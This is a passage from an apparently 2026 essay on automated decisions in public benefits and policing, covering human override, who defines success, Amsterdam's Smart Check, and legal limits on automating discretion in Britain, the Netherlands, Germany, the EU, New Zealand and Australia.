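Officials will make mistakes too. Three quarters of the files they review contain nothing wrong, so they can easily slip into approving whatever the software proposed. If they correct 80% of the real exceptions and wrongly change 5% of the sound decisions, they fix 4,000 mistakes and make 750 new ones, reducing the total from 10,000 to 6,750. If one in ten of the 6,000 people with an uncorrected exception then appeals, and half of those who appeal win, appeals fix another 300 mistakes.

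Doubling the time per file would take another 10,000 hours. At best, it would catch the 1,000 exceptions the officials had overlooked and prevent the 750 new mistakes, but it would not help the 5,000 people whose files never reached the officials. The agency would learn more by spending 1,000 of those hours on a random sample of 2,000 routine decisions. It should find about ten missed exceptions, enough to estimate roughly how many people the referral criteria miss and perhaps to see what some of them have in common.

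Where help is scarce, officials also have to ration their exceptions, as in the model by Pokharel and Das. For example, a caseworker might have one override left and two cases to come. Half of all cases would gain nothing from an override, and the rest would gain an average of eight weeks of stable housing. Keeping the override for the second case is worth four weeks on average, so she should use it on the first only if that household would gain at least four weeks. In St Louis, caseworkers used more of their overrides on a type of housing when people had recently left it and places were free. Two households with the same needs may therefore get different answers because a room was free when one of them applied.

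### When an exception route works

Officials need enough time to disagree. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites research showing that people rely on algorithms when they have to decide quickly. In Colorado, nearly all the benefit came from the more complex reports, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. If a recession raised the invented agency's referrals from 2% to 3% and the agency hired nobody, each file would get 20 minutes instead of 30, but the agency could still say that a person had reviewed every file.

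They also need information that the system lacked. An official who sees only the fields the software used can do little except repeat the calculation, probably less well, while one who can phone the cleaner and ask about the 120 euros has an advantage. Appeals need new information just as much, and South Africa's grant appeals were so weak because its rules barred new evidence. But more information isn't sufficient, because the weaker bail judges used theirs badly.

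Officials' authority to override also matters, and requiring a supervisor's approval can bias how they use it. In the bail study, pretrial officers could recommend departing from the algorithm in certain situations if a supervisor agreed. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. One likely reason is that a released defendant who commits a crime can cause a scandal, while unnecessary detention rarely attracts attention. A benefits official faces a similar imbalance, because an auditor can find a wrong payment in the accounts but not a wrong refusal. To counter this, an agency could require approval only for overrides that leave the claimant worse off.

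Officials should also record their reasons. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that agencies should keep records at every stage, from commissioning a system to dealing with its effects, so that others can review both single decisions and the whole process. They say explaining the model to claimants is a poor substitute because it leaves the people affected to find the fault and challenge it. They also warn that too much information can hide what matters. For an override, officials need only write a few lines stating what the software decided, which fact it lacked, and what they did about it. They should also make an entry when they agree with the software, because otherwise the agency can't tell whether they checked the letter.

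These records are most useful if they lead to a better rule. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 exceptions in the invented agency involve final payments from a former job. Each year, officials would see 1,500 of them through referral and correct 1,200. If the agency noticed the pattern and changed the rule to ignore such payments, it would correct all 3,000, including the 1,500 that no official had seen. It would also free 750 hours for more unusual cases.

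But someone with power over the rule must be required to respond. Once 50 overrides cite the same fact, the agency could require the department in charge to propose an amendment within three months or explain publicly why the rule should stand. If the department replies that the legislature meant to count holiday pay, officials would have to stop making that exception, but the cleaner would at least know where to direct an objection.

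## Who should define success

If enough officials override the software because of holiday pay, the department in charge of the invented benefit would have to say whether such payments count as income. That assumes the department should decide. Parliament has some claim to define success because it created the benefit, and so do the software company that may have written the income check and people like the cleaner, who have to live with the result.

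### Four candidates

The legislature has the strongest formal claim to define success, because voters choose its members and can remove them. But its members often agree on a purpose only by keeping it vague. A member who wants fewer evictions and one who wants lower spending can both vote to help people "in reasonable need" without saying how many wrong refusals they would accept. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives other reasons why the US Congress often leaves such questions open. Congress may lack the technical ability to answer them, they may arise only after a law has passed, or Congress may be too divided to pass anything more.

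An agency's staff see the claims, so they know things that legislators don't, and they would be the first to meet tenants who skip meals to pay their rent. But the agency also has a budget, and its managers may start to treat cheap decisions as good ones. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) cites containing costs as a notable reason why underfunded American agencies turned to automation. Citron's law article *Technological Due Process* (2008) reports that Texas expected an automated welfare system to let it cut 60% of its eligibility workers within two years. Florida cut the workforce of its Department of Children and Family Services by 43% after automating benefits.

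Programmers and suppliers have a better case for helping to define success than their critics usually admit. A coded-rule system needs an exact definition of income, so programmers may be the first to discover that a law doesn't contain one, or that two of its aims conflict. But nobody elected programmers or suppliers, and a supplier earns more by selling one product to forty agencies than by building one for each, even if the agencies work under different laws. Suppliers' choices also affect much of government. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) quotes the US senator Gary Peters as saying in 2023 that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. Experts think the share is higher in state and local government.

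The people a system judges know best what its mistakes do to them. In a Dutch doctoral thesis by Kersing (2026), a critic of the welfare system named Ceylan calls benefits a trap that people leave more damaged than when they entered. An agency's accounts would not show that damage. But it is hard to decide who should speak for everyone else. Amsterdam has around 35,000 people on welfare, and the council that advised the city on their behalf had at most 15 members, some of whom were not claimants. People who go to meetings may want different things from people who are afraid to open their post. The system's decisions also affect taxpayers and families on the waiting list.

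### How the choice slips to designers

Designers often end up deciding what counts as success because nobody else has. Citron argues that programmers routinely change rules when translating them into code. They seldom mean to make policy, and *The Automated Administrative State* attributes the wrong rules in benefit systems mostly to mistakes or inattention. But an American agency that openly changed such a rule would normally have to publish a proposal and consider public comments. A programmer who changes it by accident does neither, and has no legal authority to make policy.

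The cost of programming can also determine which policies an agency considers. Citron cites Rochelle Hahn, who worked for a legal aid website in Massachusetts and said IT specialists had talked officials out of benefit policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. An agency might drop an exemption for holiday pay because it would take six weeks to program. By the time the cleaner applied, everyone might have forgotten that the exemption had been an option.

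*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) describes a similar loss of control when agencies buy their systems. American procurement rules aim at goals such as fair competition and good value, and generally let only losing bidders challenge a purchase. Federal law also exempts contracts from the duty to invite public comment. An agency can therefore acquire a definition of fraud through an ordinary purchase, without having to ask the public about it. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* warns that proposals to use AI may bypass even a local government's normal bidding process.

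Mulligan and Bamberger describe how, in 2002, the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery shops serving Muslim East African communities from accepting food stamps. Its fraud detection system had flagged large purchases made minutes apart and many payments in whole dollars. But women often shopped there in groups of two or three, which explained the purchases minutes apart. Families often lacked transport, so they made fewer trips and bought more each time, sometimes a whole goat to freeze. They also tended to order meat by the dollar instead of the pound. Mulligan and Bamberger consider it a policy decision whether to use one model for all shoppers or separate models for groups with different habits. A shopkeeper could have contributed to that decision without knowing any statistics.

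Wisconsin bought the risk score that judges used in the Loomis case. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had deliberated about how the score should treat gender, and they conclude that it left the matter to the supplier. They also cite research by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County supplied its algorithm and details of how the county had developed it. Most of the agencies had no record of which problems their models should address or how to measure success, so they could not produce a definition of success for anyone to dispute.

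Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such design choices as policy, decided with expert reasoning, public participation and political oversight. They also recommend "contestable design", in which the software shows staff the settings that embody values and lets people keep revising them. One objection is that public procedure is slow. Caputo points out that the US government recently took three years to change one number in an air quality standard, receiving 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page explanation. Agencies could not realistically finish a system if every software setting required the same process.

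### One threshold from statute to code

An agency therefore has to know which settings deserve a public decision. Amazon's Rekognition software, which some American police departments use to compare photographs of suspects with a database of faces, contains a good example. It reports a match when two faces are similar enough to pass a threshold. A lower threshold finds more suspects but also more innocent people. The number can reach a police officer's screen without any public body having chosen it:

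1. **Statute.** The legislature gives the police power to investigate crimes. The law contains no figure for how closely two faces must match.
2. **Contract.** The police department buys a ready-made product. Its lawyers check the price and the bidding process.
3. **Code.** The threshold is 80%, because that is the supplier's default. Amazon's own guide recommended 99% for many police uses.
4. **Use.** An officer runs a search and sees a match.

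Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union left the threshold at 80% and searched for members of Congress. The software wrongly matched 28 of them, about 5%, with people who had been arrested. A disproportionate number of the 28 were African-American or Latino.

After a statute is passed and before a contract is signed, elected representatives should decide in public how many false matches to accept for each extra suspect identified. That step is now missing. Suppose tests show that in 1,000 searches, a match threshold of 80% would identify 90 suspects and 50 innocent people, while 99% would identify 60 suspects and two innocent people. The lower threshold finds 30 more suspects and produces 48 more false matches, or 1.6 for each extra suspect. An engineer can supply those figures but has no special knowledge of whether 1.6 is too many. The contract should require a threshold that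 fits the representatives' decision.

The same test would work for a benefits agency. Someone with a public mandate should approve any setting that affects who gets paid or investigated, and the designers can choose the others.

### Combining people's preferences

WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, was an early attempt to let affected people design an algorithm directly. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food to organisations that can use it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff compared pairs of possible deliveries, which differed in factors such as distance and local poverty, and chose which delivery should go ahead. The researchers used these choices to build a model of each participant's preferences.

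When food came in, each model ranked the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda count combined the rankings. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. Suppose the food could go to a nearby hostel, a clinic further away or a distant school in the poorest district. Donors and volunteers prefer them in that order, while staff and recipient organisations prefer the reverse. If all four groups count equally, every option gets four points.

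The result then depends on the weights. If staff and recipient organisations together hold 60% of the weight, the school scores 1.2, the clinic 1.0 and the hostel 0.8. If donors and volunteers hold 60%, the hostel scores highest instead. Lee and colleagues also asked the participants about the weights, but somebody still had to choose the participants.

The method suits a charity because no hostel has a legal right to the food, but a benefits agency could not let a vote override someone's entitlement. People comparing pairs of deliveries also have no way to say that there should be no algorithm at all, which is what the claimants' representatives in Amsterdam wanted to say.

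### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit without notice. Payments may be late during an investigation, and more than half of investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a predictive model that would eventually take over the screening. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, describes how the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before.

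The city had several definitions of success. Its documents projected that it would save 2.4 million euros a year and spare up to 125 people debt collection. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, they also called for fewer investigations, a higher share of investigations ending in rejection, no bias against vulnerable groups and better results than caseworkers achieved. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register defined success more loosely, as whether the new method was "better for Amsterdam citizens".

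In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others. In March 2022, the council told the city to stop. According to the city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the council thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, and objected to using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also considered the use of personal data disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

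The city removed age and some other variables, then carried on. The council had influenced how the model worked but not whether the city would use one. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree. He may have been right, but whether a fraud rate of 3% justifies scoring every applicant is not a technical question. The city's better reply was that caseworkers already looked at every application, and that until 2007 officials had visited every applicant at home.

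Officials also had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports obtained these results for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

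Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. When groups differ in how many applications really need investigating, making a model equal on one measure tends to make it unequal on another. Officials chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice was reasonable, but it affected who would have to explain their bank statements to an investigator, so elected councillors should have made it.

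The data scientists then changed how much each past case counted in training, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other people grew. When the city tried the model on live applications in 2023, the bias partly reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men for investigation, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others.

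Openresearch.amsterdam and Lighthouse Reports give conflicting accounts of the pilot. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and made fewer false accusations, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the main change was an increase in investigations, which were hardly more likely than before to find anything. Lighthouse's account is easier to check because it published the aggregate figures, but it relied on the city to calculate them, and the city could not reproduce all of its own results.

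Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold, a risk score of 0.56, was too low. More than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have led to fewer investigations, but the low threshold does not explain the new bias.

In November 2023 the city's outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, recommended ending the project because the city had not shown that it needed the project enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month the responsible alderman, Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April.

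No model could have met that condition, and neither could the caseworkers, who had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. If councillors had set the condition in 2019, the team could have told them it was impossible to meet before spending years on the model. The councillors could then have compared Smart Check with the caseworkers, or decided that a city should not score welfare applicants whatever the comparison showed.

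### Does visibility settle who may decide?

Smart Check was much more open than most systems of its kind. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, describes fraud detection algorithms in public benefits as opaque and largely unaccountable to the people they affect. Caputo wants to make government more "scrutable", meaning that outsiders can understand its decisions and identify who is responsible for them. He proposes three legal changes for agencies that use AI:

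- A "Model and System Dossier" would document each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions.
- A "material-model-change trigger" would require new procedure when an update amounts to amending the rule that the system applies.
- "Deference to audit" would lead courts to trust agencies that had audited their systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

The dossier would clearly help the agencies that could not tell Brauneis and Goodman what their models were for. The trigger could stop an agency from quietly raising a cut-off in a recession. Caputo also expects audits to cost less than case-by-case procedure, because an agency can often use one evaluation for many decisions.

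But Caputo himself calls scrutability only a precondition for accountability. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council knew which facts the model used and why the city wanted it, yet the council and the city still disagreed about whether it should exist. More documents would not have determined which of them had the last word. The Dutch register now covers over 1,300 algorithms from more than 500 public bodies, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), but being able to look up a system there does not give a claimant a say in it.

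Whoever writes the standard for a fairness audit also defines part of success. If the standard required equal rates, Smart Check's first version would have failed on any row of the table, but an auditor who only wanted to protect non-Dutch applicants could have passed it on the last row.

Caputo argues that the hardest questions, trade-offs between values, need democratic approval, and that AI should only help people see what they are choosing. He distinguishes these from high-volume decisions on things like benefits, which he describes as matching facts to fairly definite criteria. The cleaner's claim looks like the second kind, but the result depends on whether her holiday pay should count, which is partly a choice about who deserves help. An agency that sorted its systems into these two types could miss a choice like this inside a routine calculation. A dossier would help most if it named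 the person who made each such choice and the law that gave them the power to make it.

### Where the candidates' supporters part

People who trust the legislature to define success usually believe that it can state its aims before cases arise. Those who prefer the agency or the claimants doubt this, because nobody may realise that missed rent is a poor measure of need until they meet a tenant who skips meals to pay the rent. A legislature can still settle a good deal in advance. For example, it could decide that one wrong refusal is as bad as nine wrong payments and let the agency find the best measure of need. It would then have to check the results, because the agency could apply that ratio and still be measuring the wrong thing.

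They also disagree about whether the trade-offs are technical or political. Designers can sometimes remove a conflict. In the American health care programme, predicting avoidable costs instead of total costs would have served the aim of saving money better and selected more Black patients. Amsterdam had no such option for reconciling its competing measures of fairness. Technical staff should therefore have the first chance to show that a conflict is avoidable, but if it isn't, their expertise gives them no better claim than anyone else to choose who loses.

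The hardest disagreement is over who may revise the definition of success later. An agency can revise it within days, but it can also use that power to save money at claimants' expense. Waiting for the legislature protects claimants from this but leaves them with known mistakes for months or years. One compromise would let the agency make temporary changes in claimants' favour, within a spending limit, but require the legislature's prior approval for any change that took money away from them. A finance ministry would reasonably insist on a low limit.

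Claimants' representatives also need some power to start a revision, because officials can easily accept only part of the advice they get. If the Participation Council had had the right to demand a vote, it could have put its case to Amsterdam's elected councillors in March 2022, two years before they ended the project.

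## Who may allow an exception under the law

The cleaner still has to pay her March rent while the department works out whether holiday pay counts as income. Whether an official may help her now depends on who set the 1,000-euro limit. If the legislature wrote it into the statute, an official who ignores it breaks the law. But if the statute provides only that the agency "may" pay people in reasonable need, and the agency chose the limit itself so that its offices would treat people alike, then the agency has discretion. Courts in Britain and many other common law countries require it to keep using that discretion.

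### The duty to keep listening

The leading case is the House of Lords' *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). In the late 1960s the British government could pay firms a grant towards new industrial plant, normally 20% of the cost. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million in three years on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The ministry refused to pay grants for any item that cost less than £25, so the company stood to lose at least £800,000. British Oxygen argued that a body with discretion may not bind itself with a rule.

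The company lost that argument. Lord Reid accepted that a ministry with many similar applications would almost certainly develop a policy "so precise that it could well be called a rule". He saw no objection as long as the ministry was always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say, though it didn't have to hear them in person. The ministry had met this requirement because its officials had carefully considered everything the company put to them.

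Lawyers say that an authority "fetters" its discretion if it refuses to listen to new arguments. The rule against this gives modest protection, because an official must consider the argument but need not accept it. The cleaner could send in the letter about her holiday pay, and an official would have to consider whether it justified paying her. If the limit is in the statute, the rule does not help her, because there is no discretion to fetter. Two agencies could therefore run identical software with the same limit, and only the agency whose limit is not in the statute would be acting unlawfully.

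The legal researchers Maxwell and Tomlinson think the same concerns apply whether a policy is in a document or in an algorithm. They must be right in principle, but code makes it easier to stop listening to applicants, because whoever designs the application form may also decide whether the cleaner's letter can reach anyone.

Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, suggested in *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers, that where the law gives someone discretion, a system without that person's oversight may be unlawful. Agencies might have to limit AI to raising "red flags" for an official to examine. The official would need the authority and competence to change the result, and would have to consider all the relevant data. But Sales also pointed out that judges increasingly value policies that officials apply consistently, provided the policies allow for unusual cases.

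An agency could try to satisfy both concerns by automating ordinary claims and having an official consider any claimant who raises something new. *British Oxygen* seems to permit this, because Lord Reid did not ask officials to rethink their policy for every applicant. But if the agency's only explanation for a refusal is "income too high", the cleaner has no reason to write back about holiday pay.

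A language model could read her letter, but it is unclear whether that would count as the agency listening. Under the *Carltona* doctrine, British officials can normally exercise a minister's powers without a formal delegation. Sales warns agencies not to assume that the doctrine extends to software. He says a public body should first ask whether it has the legal power to use software to make decisions.

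The law therefore has to settle whether software may decide a case and whether anyone will consider what is unusual about it. A legislature can answer the first question in a single clause without answering the second.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

A duty to use discretion does not help people if everyone in authority believes there is none, as happened to tens of thousands of Dutch families who received childcare benefit.

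The Dutch tax authority paid the childcare benefit in advance, and parents paid the rest of the bill themselves. For years the authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share were entitled to nothing. If a family had a bill of 12,000 euros, received a benefit of 10,000 euros and paid only 1,500 of its 2,000 euro share, the authority would demand all 10,000 euros back. If it had instead paid the benefit in proportion to the 11,500 euros the family could account for, the family would have been entitled to 9,583 euros and owed 417.

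Each institution could say another was responsible. The tax authority said the statute compelled it to recover the money. The country's highest court for these disputes, a division of the Council of State, agreed and treated the harsh result as the legislature's choice. Parliament had passed the statute without a general hardship clause, and many of its members had demanded a tough line on benefit fraud, especially after a 2013 scandal over false claims by a Bulgarian gang.

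On 23 October 2019 the Council of State changed its case law and held that the authority could set the benefit in proportion to what parents had paid, and could recover less than the full amount in special circumstances. Parliament had not changed the relevant provisions. On the new reading, officials had had this discretion all along, while they and the judges were telling parents that it did not exist.

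Parliament added a hardship clause in 2020, allowing the finance minister to give relief where the law caused serious unfairness. The clause resembles Aristotle's equity. The court's ruling lets the authority make proportionate decisions in ordinary cases, while under the clause only the minister can depart further from the law. A distant official is more likely to treat exceptional cases alike but less likely to hear about them. In either case, Dutch administrative law lets a parent demand reasons, object to the authority and then go to court, though parents had these rights throughout the affair.

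In December 2020 the parliamentary committee report *Unprecedented Injustice* found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the administration. The government resigned the following month. In 2021 the Council of State's judges published a review of their own work, in which they accepted that they had kept to the strict line for too long.

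The authority used a risk model to choose which applications to check, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. But people demanded the repayments and dismissed the appeals. An option to override the software would not have helped a caseworker who believed the law forbade her to use it.

### Keeping software away from judgement

German law tries to protect discretion from automation by keeping the two separate. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows software alone to issue an administrative decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment exists where the courts accept an authority's own judgement on whether a condition is met, as they do with an examiner's view of a candidate's answer.

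Any power to depart from the normal result therefore stays with an official, who must use it for its legal purpose and normally give reasons. A court can check for misuse. When a case is automated, section 24 of the same Act requires the authority to consider important facts the person supplies that the automatic procedure would have missed. The cleaner's letter contains such a fact, but an official would still need a legal ground to act on it.

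The ban in section 35a is narrower than it looks. Covilla (2024) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* that German law recognises this kind of judgement about conditions only in specific cases. In other cases, the courts decide for themselves what a vague term means. Under German law, "in reasonable need" might therefore have one correct answer that a judge can check, and section 35a would then allow an agency to let software find it. Covilla reports that German scholars also call the ban too broad, because automation could help to investigate complex facts. But the ban covers only decisions that software makes entirely by itself, so an official can still use software for research.

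Most German social benefits fall instead under section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the particular case. This test suits benefits better, because unusual claims can arise under even the simplest rule. But someone must decide in advance what counts as a reason, and a claim at 1,001 euros looks routine.

Spain's law on automated administration does not mention discretion, and Covilla concludes that Spanish authorities may automate discretionary decisions. Under a non-binding government charter of digital rights, such automation should have statutory authority and specific safeguards. Estonia considered letting software choose among options listed in internal guidelines, which would have turned discretion into something close to a fixed policy.

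Covilla gives the example of an inspector who finds rotten fruit and may close the shop, fine the owner or publicise the matter in the local paper. The inspector judges first whether the fruit is rotten and then which penalty fits. An authority could automate the parts of the procedure that need no judgement, such as checking the owner's licence, and leave the choice of penalty to the inspector. Covilla would also let AI contribute to both judgements where they depend on correlations and predictions.

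The cautious version would also suit a housing agency. Software would check the applicant's age, address and tenancy, and an official would decide whether she is in need. The agency would keep most of the savings, and someone would have the power to act on her letter. The danger is that designers will automate the assessment of income because it is a number, even though it is unclear what that number should include in the cleaner's case.

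### European rights to human intervention

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision of any type that is based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The main exception for a benefits agency is where national or EU law authorises the automation and protects the person's rights.

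In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on an automated result. The credit agency SCHUFA had given a German woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A housing agency whose officials nearly always follow a model's score might therefore come under Article 22, even if an official signs every letter.

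Covilla reads the judgment as allowing automation to involve discretion, with safeguards such as transparency and human intervention on request. But the person who intervenes may have no power to make an exception. If the law sets the limit at 1,000 euros and the cleaner is one euro over it, an official can listen to her, check the figure, and still refuse her.

A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), may be more useful to the cleaner. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how different data would have changed the result. The agency could tell the cleaner that it would have paid her if her March income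 had been under 1,000 euros, and list the payments it counted. She would then see the 120 euros and know what to dispute.

The EU's AI Act classes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, which adds duties for the organisations that build and use it. The people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and agencies must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. These duties now apply only from December 2027.

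The AI Act lets a human overseer override a system's output, but it gives her no power to depart from benefits law. The Act is also aimed at systems that infer how to produce their results, and its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. It therefore probably doesn't cover a program that compares 1,001 with 1,000, or a scheme like Robodebt, whose calculations required little more than dividing annual income by 26.

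### New Zealand's power to automate benefit decisions

New Zealand has taken a more permissive approach. Its parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill under urgency in late May 2026, without public submissions. The bill received royal assent on 4 June (New Zealand Parliament, 2026).

The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), the official account of the bill, describes a general power to approve an automated system "to make any decision, exercise any power" or comply with any obligation under provisions specified in the law. The older law clearly authorised automation only for limited purposes, such as counting some child support payments as income. But the ministry's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* shows that it was already automating some processes that included discretionary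 decisions.

In the annual review of benefits, for example, the law gave officials discretion over whether to start a review, but the ministry used software to start one for everybody. The government could have told officials to choose whom to review, but it instead replaced the discretion with a duty to review listed benefits at least once every 52 weeks. This change also removes any complaint that the agency is fettering its discretion, because it no longer has discretion over whether to carry out these reviews.

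The ministry proposed three kinds of relief for people who cannot respond to a review:

| Relief | Who can get it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | Groups listed in the rules, such as people in hospital for more than 13 weeks | The ministry, which can apply it without a request |
| Exemption | A person who could not respond even with more time | The client, who must contact the ministry and satisfy it |
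| Extension | A person who needs up to 20 more working days | The ministry, once it learns of the problem |

New Zealand's exception is only a more detailed rule, so software can apply it. New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), dated 1 July, authorises this for two benefits paid to people raising other people's children. The same software suspends payment if the carer does not reply. A grandmother gets the exception automatically if the ministry's records show she has been in hospital for 14 weeks. If she has been there for ten weeks, she has to ask for relief when she may not be opening her post.

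The ministry also sends some reviews to staff before software can complete them. For example, an official must check the file if someone has reported no change in income, housing costs or disability costs for three years. This is a sensible way to find people who unknowingly receive the wrong amount, but it is not designed to find people whom the rule treats harshly.

#### The government's case

The government has good practical reasons for wanting broad powers. In June 2022, more than 900,000 people were receiving the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating bills. The ministry estimates that granting it by hand would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks each year. Nobody would gain from an official considering each grant individually. The ministry also says automatic payments reach people sooner and may spare them the stress and stigma that some young Māori mothers reported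 when they applied face to face.

The minister, Louise Upston, promised that automation would handle only straightforward decisions that "do not require discretion" (New Zealand Government, 2026). She said it would improve consistency, reduce errors and give case managers more time with clients. *Modernising our processes*, a public explanation by the benefits service, Work and Income, likewise describes decisions with clear, set criteria. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that the ministry has also said it will not use generative AI.

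The general power and the ministry's own Automated Decision-Making Standard are both wider than those promises. The standard appeared in another New Zealand Gazette notice, *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), dated 7 May. Under the standard, before anyone automates a discretionary decision, staff must identify the legal risks and then reduce them, remove them or have the "business owner" accept them. The business owner is whoever is accountable for the automated process. An administrator could therefore accept the risk that a court would find the automation unlawful, although claimants would bear most of the consequences.

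#### The critics' case

The Green Party (2026) objects that a computer cannot assess whether the rules fit a particular person. That is certainly true of software that follows set rules. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) describes a man whose wife has young-onset dementia. He reportedly spent about a year trying to stop automated notices to her about work opportunities, while staff agreed that the system was hard to interrupt. Nobody he spoke to disputed that her case was exceptional, but staff seem to have lacked a practical way to act on it.

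The charity, which supports disabled people, also argues that the ministry decides for itself what counts as straightforward and can change its standard whenever it likes. The second claim is slightly too strong. The ministry says the bill sets out what the standard must take into account and requires wider consultation, including with the Human Rights Commissioner. But the ministry does not need parliament's approval for a new version. The Privacy Commissioner supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the general power.

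CCS Disability Action contrasts New Zealand with the EU, where AI that decides welfare eligibility counts as high-risk. But it describes New Zealand's software as rules-based automation that applies set criteria, so the AI Act's high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply to the same program in Europe, though Article 22 of the GDPR would.

Its main criticism is that a system built to save money will tend to refuse people. The ministry expects only one policy in the bill to save money, about 20.5 million New Zealand dollars net over five years. Previously, if a caregiver did not reply to questions about a child turning 18, the child stayed on the benefit until 31 December. Now software removes the child on their 18th birthday unless the caregiver confirms that the child is still in education and financially dependent.

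Suppose 1,000 caregivers do not reply, and 300 of their children are still dependent and at school. The old default would wrongly pay for 700 children, while the new one would wrongly exclude 300. The new default results in fewer mistakes, but it is worse if a wrong refusal does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a wrong payment. Neither default is neutral, so the choice needed a public argument, but the bill passed in a day or two, which left little time for one.

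Claimants can at least challenge the result. The standard requires the ministry to tell people the outcome, who is accountable, in general terms how the system reached the decision, and how to appeal. A person with the power to correct the decision must conduct the review, and can look beyond the part that software handled. This is much better than South Africa's bar on new evidence, but a caregiver may not be able to tell from a general description of the process which fact to challenge.

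### Australia's "evaluative determinations"

Australia's bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, openly addresses automated judgement. The government introduced it on 14 May 2026, according to the Justice and Equity Centre's *NDIS ‘Future Generations’ Bill* (2026). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July that the bill would allow computer systems to make "evaluative determinations". The bill's explanatory memorandum defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind.

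The reference to a state of mind is there because many statutes require an official to be "satisfied" of something, even a fact as simple as an applicant's address. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court considered a letter, partly produced by computer, that appeared to let a man off the interest on his tax debt. The majority held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding, so he could not rely on it. If automated approvals of disability support were open to the same objection, both participants and the government could suffer. Clear authority for software to be "satisfied" would protect them.

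The broader case for automating judgement is that AI could treat people both consistently and as individuals. If that worked, banning it would leave claimants with the rigid software and inconsistent officials they have now. Sales describes the same hope in his lecture, but doubts that present AI is well suited to judgements such as whether someone is of good character.

The bill's definition does not distinguish between confirming an address and deciding how much help a disabled person reasonably needs. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objects that the bill would allow automation where the law would ordinarily rely on human judgement, which he calls particularly concerning when people's most basic rights are at stake. He wants much better safeguards against wrong or unlawful decisions, and says the bill would make automated decisions harder to review. A narrower law could authorise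 software to establish listed facts but leave evaluations to officials, or let software make an evaluation only in the applicant's favour.

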